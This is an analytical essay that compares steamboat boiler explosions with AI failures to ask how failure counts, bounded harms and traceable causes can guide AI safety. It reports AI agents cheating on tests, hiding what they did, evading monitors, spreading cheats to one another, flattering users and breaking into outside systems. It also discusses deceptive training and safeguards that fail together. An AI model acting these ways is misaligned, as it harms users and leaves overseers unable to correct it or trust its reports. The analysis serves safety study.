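Small failures might stand in for large ones that are too rare to count. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made this idea famous in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones in proportion.

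The safety engineer Fred Manuele reported in 2011 that nobody could find Heinrich's original data. He also argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones, so a company can reduce cuts and sprains without making a fatal accident less likely. The usual example is BP's refinery at Texas City, where a tower overfilled with fuel in 2005 and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that its refining processes were safe.

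Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, and his idea is sound for those. The corrosion an inspector finds in a plate is an early stage of the same process that bursts a boiler, so Hartford's counts of corrosion were a good guide to explosions from that cause, but not to those caused by cracks hidden inside lap joints. Likewise, snags and explosions both wrecked steamboats, but removing snags would not have prevented explosions.

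Counts of AI failures can look like Heinrich's triangle too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. For each severe incident (irreversible or critical harm), there are about five significant, 11 minor and 12 negligible ones. This triangle has a far narrower base than Heinrich's, probably because people seldom post about an agent's small mistakes. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many runs went without incident, so the ratio reflects what people report more than how agents behave.

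The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, applies a similar idea to AI. The idea depends on small and large failures having the same cause. There is some evidence that they can. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment. Cheating on small tasks is therefore a reason for concern about larger ones. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety, because a model might misbehave only when more is at stake.

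### Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless cars are a favourable case for learning from frequent failures because crashes are common enough to count, most are minor, and people have long counted human drivers' crashes. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 182 such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. A Poisson count of 182 has a standard deviation of between 13 and 14, so chance cannot explain a gap of 841.

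Crashes with a serious injury or a death were rarer still, at about three against the 58 expected of human drivers. The Poisson range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human figure. By June the fleet had driven almost the 275 million miles that the benchmark for deaths requires. The company's main comparison doesn't settle whether the fleet has fewer deaths than human drivers would, because it counts deaths and serious injuries together.

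These figures also bear on Heinrich's triangle. Human drivers had about 18 injury crashes for each serious one, and Waymo's cars had about 60. If the human ratio had applied to Waymo, its 182 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been under 1 per cent. Some of the difference may come from Waymo reporting minor injuries more completely than human drivers do. Still, an estimate of serious crashes based on minor ones would probably have been too high by a factor of about three.

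The comparison is only as good as the human benchmark. Federal researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for them, though it acknowledges that this share may differ between cities. It adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much driving in snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate is based on its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to be based on crashed vehicles too. Using crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

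Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The company has to report crashes to the federal government, it publishes the data behind its rates, and the method appeared in a journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of 25.3 million miles also found 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for bodily injury.

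The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company. Firms must report crashes but not how far their cars drove, and only Waymo reports mileage voluntarily. The researchers also had to read crash descriptions to decide which incidents a human driver would have reported, and only 22 per cent of 736 crashes qualified. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as driverless fleets grow.

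### Failure rates for AI agents

Counts of agent failures are less developed. The closest thing to a crash rate is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test of reward hacking gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives results for some of the 20 models the company tested.

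| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. The differences near the top are less certain, since the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Repeating a scenario does little to narrow this range, because it shows only how a model behaves in that scenario. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to about 12 per cent of similar ones.

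The number of runs in these tests is known, but the conditions are artificial and the rates depend heavily on the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs in Gray Swan's tests, but in up to 34 per cent in peralice's experiments. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. None of these figures measures how often models cheat in everyday use. A model that does well on cheating also need not do well on other failures. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which cheated more than the leading models, were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

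METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, but it doesn't record exposure, meaning how much the agents were used. The list began with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of the 44 cases, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting examples from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating.

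The 44 cases can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody has counted the runs they came from. Comparing companies by their number of cases would also be misleading. Anthropic's published reports supplied 21 cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, but the difference may reflect how much each company disclosed. METR warned that it could not rule out much worse incidents that companies had missed or kept to themselves.

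Marten's list of explosions had the same weakness but was still useful for working out causes, and METR's list works similarly. In 25 of the cases the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five of these it hid it well enough that it might have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This suggests that routine monitoring could have caught all of these cases, though incidents in which an agent erased the evidence would be the least likely to reach the list.

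Agents working together also do not fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents copied each other's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work.

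Copying of this kind makes a large number of runs less informative than it looks. Suppose none of the 25,600 agents in 100 networks of 256 fails. If the agents were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.01 per cent. If the agents in each network tended to fail or behave well together, there would be only 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3 per cent. Counting steamboat explosions raised the same question on a small scale, because the Moselle's four boilers burst together in a single explosion.

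### Whether a model's record applies to its successor

The steamboat figures could build up over decades because the boats changed slowly. Langlois and colleagues, following the historian Louis Hunter, say the essential design of the western engine was complete by the end of the 1830s. Later builders mostly added power and made small improvements, so an explosion in 1840 was still informative about boats built in 1850.

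AI developers replace their models much faster, and the failure rate can change a lot with each release. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent. A prediction for the newer model based on the older one's record would have been too pessimistic. A change in training could just as easily make such a prediction too optimistic. The difference between two releases is also small compared with the difference between today's models and much stronger ones.

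Waymo's software also changes, so its 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the driver. Waymo judges each release before putting it on the road, rather than treating the total as proof that the next version is safe, and then uses the crash record to check those judgements. This works partly because the task stays much the same between versions and because each version builds up a crash record over millions of miles.

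A new AI model starts with few runs, and a long record for its predecessor cannot make up for that, because most of the uncertainty in comparing two failure rates comes from the side with fewer failures. Developers can quickly collect enough data on common faults by giving each new model the same tests, as Gray Swan does, and by watching its first weeks of use. But a rare fault that appears on average once a year, across all the use of a model, has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first six months. By then the developer may have replaced the model with another that has the same fault.

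## Bounded failures

People can cope with a fault that rarely appears, as long as they can recover when it does. Failures are bounded when people can learn and try again even after the worst case.

A technology can do little harm on average and still have unbounded failures. Suppose one technology kills 10,000 people a year for a century, or a million in all. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive during that century, and otherwise harms nobody. The second technology's expected toll is lower, at 800,000 deaths. But people could learn from the first technology's accidents throughout the century, whereas the second's first accident would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

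A bounded failure can still be irreversible. Nobody could bring back the people who died on the Moselle, but Congress and the boat-builders could still act on what had happened. Conversely, a failure is unbounded if it takes away people's ability to repair the damage, even if the damage is repairable in principle.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) similarly called a risk endurable if those affected could recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would annihilate or irreversibly cripple them. Whether a risk is endurable depends on which group is meant. A boiler explosion was terminal for the people it killed but endurable for the country, which was the group that had to learn from it. Bostrom counted even a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, so the term does not mean acceptable.

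### The Sultana

The steamboat Sultana shows how terrible a bounded failure can be. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the boat was carrying more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi in April 1865, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. Its legal capacity was 376 passengers, but the government paid for each man carried. One boiler was bulging and leaking. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* reports that the captain was short of money and chose a quick repair, with a patch thinner than the original boiler wall. On 27 April, near Memphis, three of the four boilers burst and the boat burned.

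*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* puts the death toll at more than 1,700. ASME gives a range of 1,500 to 1,900, and some official counts were as low as 1,100. A toll of 1,700 is about two-thirds of the 2,560 deaths that the Commissioner of Patents counted in all steamboat explosions from 1816 to 1848, and about 150 times the average number killed per explosion in that period.

The harm was still confined to one boat. Other vessels picked up survivors, and the country's engineers, inspectors and legislators could go on working. Anyone could have worked out the maximum death toll in advance by counting the people on board. Past explosions would have been a much worse guide, because even the Moselle's had killed only about 150 people.

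The Sultana's boilers were a new tubular type in which many narrow tubes carried hot gas through the water. This design saved fuel, but mud collected between the tubes, and the water could fall below the upper tubes when a boat leaned to one side. In early 1866, three more boats with tubular boilers exploded within six days. US Deadly Events' *1866 — Jan 28, steamer Miami boiler explosion & fire* quotes a historian's total of about 365 deaths, though its own estimates for two of the boats are well below what newspapers reported at the time.

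People first blamed the crews. The inspection service then banned tubular boilers "almost overnight", according to a directory of steamboats quoted in US Deadly Events' *1866 — Jan 30, Steamer Missouri boiler explosion*, and many owners refitted their boats. Osborne's *In Cincinnati, the United States Mail Steamboat Company replaces the tubular boilers* describes one company that took them out of a new boat and went back to an older type. These changes came only after nine months and four disasters. But boats with the same weakness exploded one at a time, so owners could still refit the rest.

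### A model of surviving failures

A simple model shows how much learning from failures depends on their being bounded. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real technology. Suppose a technology starts with a failure rate of 0.08 and people want to reduce it to 0.002. These are close to the numbers of explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers in 1825 and 1853. If each failure teaches people enough to cut the remaining rate by 20 per cent, the number of failures they need is:

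n = ln(0.002 ÷ 0.08) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 16.5

So they need 17 failures. Now suppose each failure has a 5 per cent chance of being final, which means that nobody can learn from it or try again. The chance of surviving all 17 is:

0.95^17 ≈ 0.42

The table varies both assumptions.

| Cut in the rate per failure | Failures needed | Survival if 0.1% of failures are final | Survival if 1% are final | Survival if 5% are final |
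|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 99% | 94% | 74% |
| 20% | 17 | 98% | 84% | 42% |
| 5% | 72 | 93% | 48% | 2% |
| 1% | 368 | 69% | 2% | Almost 0 |

The result depends mainly on the number of failures multiplied by the chance that each is final. The starting rate matters much less. Doubling it to 0.16 adds three failures and lowers the 42 per cent to 36. Using the technology more slowly makes no difference in this model, because the risk depends on how many failures occur, however long they take. Delay helps only if people use the time to learn without failures.

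A cut of 20 per cent per failure is optimistic. On the western rivers the explosion rate fell by 90 per cent between 1825 and 1852, but this took more than 200 explosions, so the rate fell by an average of only about 1 per cent per explosion. At that pace a society would have less than a 70 per cent chance of surviving even if only one failure in a thousand were final.

The model also assumes that the chance of a failure being final stays the same. If each lesson reduced that chance by 20 per cent too, the chance of survival in the main example would rise from 42 to 78 per cent. If instead the technology became more powerful, so that each failure was 10 per cent more likely to be final than the last, the chance of survival would fall to 11 per cent.

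Even at a rate of 0.002, as much travel as the western rivers had in 1853 would produce four or five failures a year. If 5 per cent of them were final, the chance of a final failure would be about 21 per cent each year. A fortyfold improvement made steamboats tolerable because no explosion could end the whole enterprise.

### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because a society that waits for a disaster gets no chance to use the lesson. It has to foresee new threats and pay for prevention before any disaster has occurred to justify the cost. He also doubted that existing institutions and instincts would help much, because they developed through repeated experience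 of epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, none of which threatened the whole species.

One of Bostrom's examples was the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people had worried might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could safely have found that out by trying it, so physicists had to rely on calculation. His list of possible existential disasters also included a superintelligent AI whose makers gave it the wrong goal.

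The argument is almost true by definition, since a final failure leaves nobody to learn from it. It does not show that advanced AI can fail in this way, and some people think society could absorb any AI failure. People could also still learn from smaller failures. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to wipe out humanity, though he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. As with Heinrich's accidents, people can learn about large events from small ones only when both have the same cause.

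Survivors' records are also misleading. Imagine 1,000 societies that all go through 17 failures, each with a 5 per cent chance of being final. About 418 societies survive, all with records of 17 failures and no final one. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, about 983 would survive, with the same records. The 3 ÷ n rule gives the same upper limit on the risk in both cases, but it is valid only if a bad result would have appeared in somebody's data. Some philosophers think surviving is itself evidence that the risk was low, while others reply that nobody could have observed the alternative.

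A better way to find the worst case is to work out who or what a failure could affect. Counting the Sultana's passengers, for example, would have shown how many people a boiler explosion on board could put at risk. For AI, the worst case depends on how many systems have the same fault, whether bad behaviour spreads between them, whether anyone can withdraw a faulty model, and whether its safeguards would all fail together.

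### Identical copies and released weights

Boilers of the same design had different plates, crews and amounts of mud, so they seldom failed at the same moment. Copies of an AI model are identical, so they share the same faults. If a fault appears only in particular local circumstances, the copies will still fail one at a time, and the developer can withdraw the model after the first failure. But if something triggers the fault in all of them at once, the developer gets no warning from an earlier failure.

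Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The failure was huge but bounded, because the computers only stopped working.

A fault in an AI model can also reach many people overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI started restoring the previous version three days later.

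OpenAI could do this because it ran the model on its own computers. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. They can publish a corrected version later, but cannot make anyone switch to it or delete the old one. Steamboat inspectors could enforce a ban on tubular boilers because every passenger boat had to come to them once a year, but nobody has similar control over downloaded weights.

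*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* describes how this problem came up in the debate over Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely if something went wrong. Critics feared that the threat of liability would stop developers from sharing their models.

Releasing weights helps with diagnosis because outside researchers can examine the model directly. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, its failures stay bounded however many people have a copy. Releasing a model that could cause one is dangerous if nobody has yet found its worst faults. A developer that first runs the model on its own computers for some months can find the common faults while it can still withdraw the model, though a rare fault may not appear in that time.

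### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike boilers, AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another's work. Vaid tested this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

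When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted by the system cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

A cheat that was caught still showed other agents how to pass the faulty test, and it still spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

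Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. It reached only 12 per cent when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Some agents also cheated without an example to copy; in a separate experiment, 14 per cent did so after seeing six honest teammates fail.

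The timing of a warning mattered. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 82 per cent if it had. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

The spread had other limits. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In smaller tests, the habit carried over to a new problem within one conversation but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

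These experiments are good evidence that one agent's misconduct can change how others behave, even when their weights and instructions stay the same. They are weaker evidence of how far this would go in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80 per cent of the agents used the same model. Nobody yet knows whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models. Either would remove the breaks between tasks and between agents that limited the spread here.

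### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually use several safeguards, hoping that one will work when another fails, an approach known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, pointed out that this works only if the safeguards fail in different circumstances. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same circumstances, they would all fail in one case out of ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

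Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time, but in one case out of a hundred something defeats all of them at once. The total failure rate is about 1.8 per cent with two safeguards and about 1.1 per cent with three. With ten it is still about 1 per cent, which is 100 million times the rate for ten independent safeguards.

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. RLHF has close relatives in which another AI model supplies the ratings, or in which a weaker system trains a stronger one. All three methods are cheap and fit easily into how developers already train models, but Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could defeat all of them:

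- AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The last condition threatened six of the seven methods. Dung and Mai saw more promise in combining two methods with different weaknesses. One has AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and the other finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. In their analysis, only the last condition clearly defeats both.

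Dung and Mai called their analysis exploratory, and its details are not very reliable. For example, their table lists one method as not prone to deception or collusion between systems, but their text says it may be prone to both. They also did not estimate how likely any of the conditions is, and they left out monitoring and tests. Monitoring and tests might fail in different circumstances from training methods, unless a monitor has the same blind spots as the model it monitors.

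### What has contained AI failures so far

Nearly all known AI failures have been bounded by a wide margin. The agents in METR's list of incidents left evidence in their logs, and investigators could reconstruct what Claude Mythos 5 had done in AISI's hacking exercise. Even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people could still investigate the intrusion and change their systems.

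Several things kept these failures small. The developers usually ran the models themselves, so they could stop an agent or withdraw a model. Most agents had limited access, worked on one task for a limited time, and could not reach their own logs. People could easily repair many of the mistakes by restoring a file or rejecting a piece of code. The agents were also not very good at hiding what they did or at carrying on after people tried to stop them.

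The last of these limits depends on the agents' own weaknesses, so it will not last as they become more capable. In AISI's sandbox tests, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones. Restricted access and protected logs can last longer, but only if developers keep them in place as they give agents more work and more independence.

A long record of contained failures is therefore weak evidence about the worst case for a more capable model. Steamboat explosions had been contained for half a century before the Sultana. The Sultana explosion was contained too, but it killed more than ten times as many people as the one that led Congress to pass its first steamboat safety law. A passenger count before departure would have shown that the boat was carrying over six times its legal limit. Developers can similarly check an agent before they start it by listing the accounts, money,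 computing power and other systems it could reach if it misused everything it had, then removing whatever the task does not require.

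## Attributable failures

To learn from a failure they survive, people have to find out what to change. A failure is attributable when investigators can trace it to a cause specific enough to correct. For example, if they find that a boiler plate cracked because a lap joint bends under pressure, makers can use a different joint. Finding only that the boiler was too weak would not be enough, since the weakness could come from bad iron, missing stays or a corroded plate.

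"Attribution" can also mean deciding who is responsible, which is a separate question from how the failure happened. When Trevithick's boiler burst at Greenwich in 1803, people could blame the boy who had gone to catch eels, or the labourer who left the spanner on the safety valve. The mechanism was that the boiler had only one safety valve, which anybody could hold shut. Adding a second valve could make every later boiler safer, whereas dismissing the boy might have made only one safer. Deciding who is responsible helps people learn if it gives somebody a reason to investigate or correct the fault, but it hinders learning if people stop investigating once they have someone to blame.

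### Rival explanations of boiler explosions

According to Marten, the first boilers were so badly made that everyone blamed their explosions on weakness. Explosions became puzzling only later, when makers had built stronger boilers for high-pressure steam and these exploded with tremendous violence. Many people thought ordinary steam pressure could not do so much damage and looked for another cause.

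One popular theory was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Witnesses sometimes described a blue flame. Another theory was that water touching red-hot iron, or spraying into overheated steam, turned to steam faster than the valves could release it. Bernhardt also found electrical theories, some involving lightning.

Many people blamed the engineers who ran the boilers. Langlois and colleagues report that some engineers had apprenticed for only three months, and that critics accused them of negligence, drunkenness and bad character. Captain Haldeman, who later championed the Evans safety guard, wrote in 1830 that scarcely one engineer in 20 could do the calculation for a safety valve. These complaints were partly true, but nobody could learn from them which mistake had burst a particular boiler, or why that mistake was dangerous.

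### The Franklin Institute experiments

The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society founded in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts, set up a committee on explosions in 1830. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the work began. The institute had just asked its donors to pay for a costly study of water power, so the committee could not afford experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham was investigating explosions for Congress, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help the two investigators he had hired. In August he read about the institute's committee in a newspaper and offered it money.

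Alexander Dallas Bache, a physicist in his mid-twenties at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed to pay. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Bache's group worked from 1831 to 1836 and aimed to establish both some causes of explosions and "what are certainly not causes".

The group built two small boilers. One was a cylinder with brass ends, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, made of glass so that they could watch the water inside. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers in the water and the steam, and the group could compare the level on the water gauge with the true level.

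They found that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. Red-hot iron can take the oxygen out of steam and leave hydrogen behind, but hydrogen cannot explode without oxygen.

They also injected water into overheated steam, and the more water they added, the further the pressure fell. Steam is so light that even a boiler full of it holds little heat, and the water uses up that heat as it warms and evaporates.

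Red-hot iron holds far more heat. Walter Johnson, a chemist on the project, put hot iron into water and measured how much steam it made. He found that nine pounds of red-hot iron produced about one pound of steam. A rough calculation gives the same result. Take one unit of heat as the amount that warms a pound of water by 1°F. A pound of iron gives up about 0.12 units for each degree it cools, so nine pounds cooling from a dull red heat of about 1,110°F to the boiling point at 212°F give up:

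9 × 0.12 × 900 ≈ 970 units

That is almost exactly the heat needed to turn a pound of boiling water into steam. According to Bernhardt, Johnson calculated that this could raise the pressure in a typical boiler to 906 psi, more than twice what a new western boiler should have been able to hold. So people were right to fear water returning to red-hot metal, even though the theory about overheated steam was wrong.

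Steamboat engineers on the western rivers believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. To test this, the group took a boiler to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and fed it steam gradually until it burst. Invention & Technology reports that the slow increase was just as dangerous as a quick one. The finding was useful because a crew has time to notice a gradual rise and act on it.

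Other experiments tested the safety devices. To check the water level, engineers opened small taps, called gauge cocks, at different heights on the boiler and saw whether water or steam came out. A thread on a mariners' forum, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, quotes the historian John Burke's summary of the findings, which says that the taps did not show the true level and that a glass tube was much more reliable if it was free of sediment. One contributor to the thread explained that at high pressure, water turns to steam as it leaves the tap, and only an experienced operator can tell it from steam that was already in the boiler. Bache's group also found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of a fusible alloy and change its melting point, so Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube.

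Johnson led a separate study of boiler materials. He built machines to measure the strength of cast iron, wrought iron, steel and copper at high temperatures, which nobody in the United States had attempted before. The group working on the boilers also showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal not covered by water.

The institute sent its report on explosions to Congress in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. It recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. It also agreed with the popular view that careless or incompetent engineers had caused many explosions, and by then it could explain much better how their mistakes burst boilers.

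The experiments disproved other people's theories, but they were limited because Bache relied too heavily on his own. Bernhardt argues that Bache had decided early on that heat, rather than pressure, was the root cause of explosions, and designed much of the programme to produce a heat-sensing device that would replace the safety valve. This work led to the Evans safety guard.

The findings also spread slowly, because the institute printed few copies of its report. In 1866, Marten found a jury in Leicester still blaming exploding gas. He thought the real cause was the manhole, which had weakened the boiler's shell.

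Marten described a better way to diagnose an explosion, in which investigators would find out the boiler's condition just before it burst and then look for where it first tore open, because everything after the first tear was an effect of the explosion, not a cause. Newspaper reports rarely helped because they described the damage at length but usually left out the boiler's construction, size and working pressure.

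### Negligence under the 1838 law

By presuming negligence after an explosion, the steamboat law of 1838 let the courts assign responsibility without finding the mechanism.

This made some sense because a passenger could not easily examine the wreck or question the crew, but the owner could. An owner who wanted to avoid paying damages also had a reason to find out why the boiler had burst. But few passengers sued, so few owners had to explain an explosion in court. Langlois and colleagues attribute the small number of lawsuits to attitudes towards suing at the time and to owners' lack of money.

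Even a successful lawsuit might not have taught boiler-makers anything. If the owner offered no explanation, the court could award damages without deciding whether the iron, the pump or the engineer had failed. Langlois and colleagues think the end of the presumption of negligence in 1852 made little difference to owners, who already faced strict standards under the common law.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

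OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025 is one of the clearest cases of an AI failure that a company traced to a cause. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published this account on 2 May, four days after it began to withdraw the update.

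OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mostly listed planned remedies, such as changes to training and more safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison had called it "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) welcomed the company's second explanation and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

The second account traced the failure to training. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

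Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 70 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If it counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which answer training favours.

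The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the problem worse. It also explains that OpenAI missed the problem before release because none of its tests looked specifically for excessive agreeableness, and the usual tests and a small user trial found nothing wrong. Some expert testers had expressed concern about the model's style, but OpenAI relied on the good test results.

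This diagnosis was specific enough for OpenAI to know which signals to reconsider and which test to add. It is less certain which change did the most harm. OpenAI undid all the changes at once by going back to the old version, so it could not tell from the improvement how much harm each had done. To find out, it would have had to retrain the model with one change removed at a time.

The cause was unusually easy to find because OpenAI still had the previous version, knew what it had changed, and had about 500 million weekly users who could notice the difference. A fault in every version would have been much harder to trace, because there would have been no good version to compare it with.

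### The school in Minab

In other cases people disagree about whether AI played any part in a failure. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played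 in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts could both be true. Suppose an old record listed the school as a military building. The software could have processed that record as its designers intended, and an officer could have approved the target because the system was usually right. Palantir could then truthfully say that its software had not malfunctioned, and officials that people had relied on it too much. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether this happened.

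To settle the question, investigators would need to know what the record contained, what the software did with it, who received the warnings, and how long the person who approved the strike had to check it. The military holds much of this evidence and is one of the parties that may be at fault. Britain's 1882 inquiry law had a similar weakness, because it required independent investigations of factory explosions but exempted government boilers.

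Without this information, developers cannot tell whether to change the model, the data or the way people check targets, and changing the wrong one could leave the danger as it was.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

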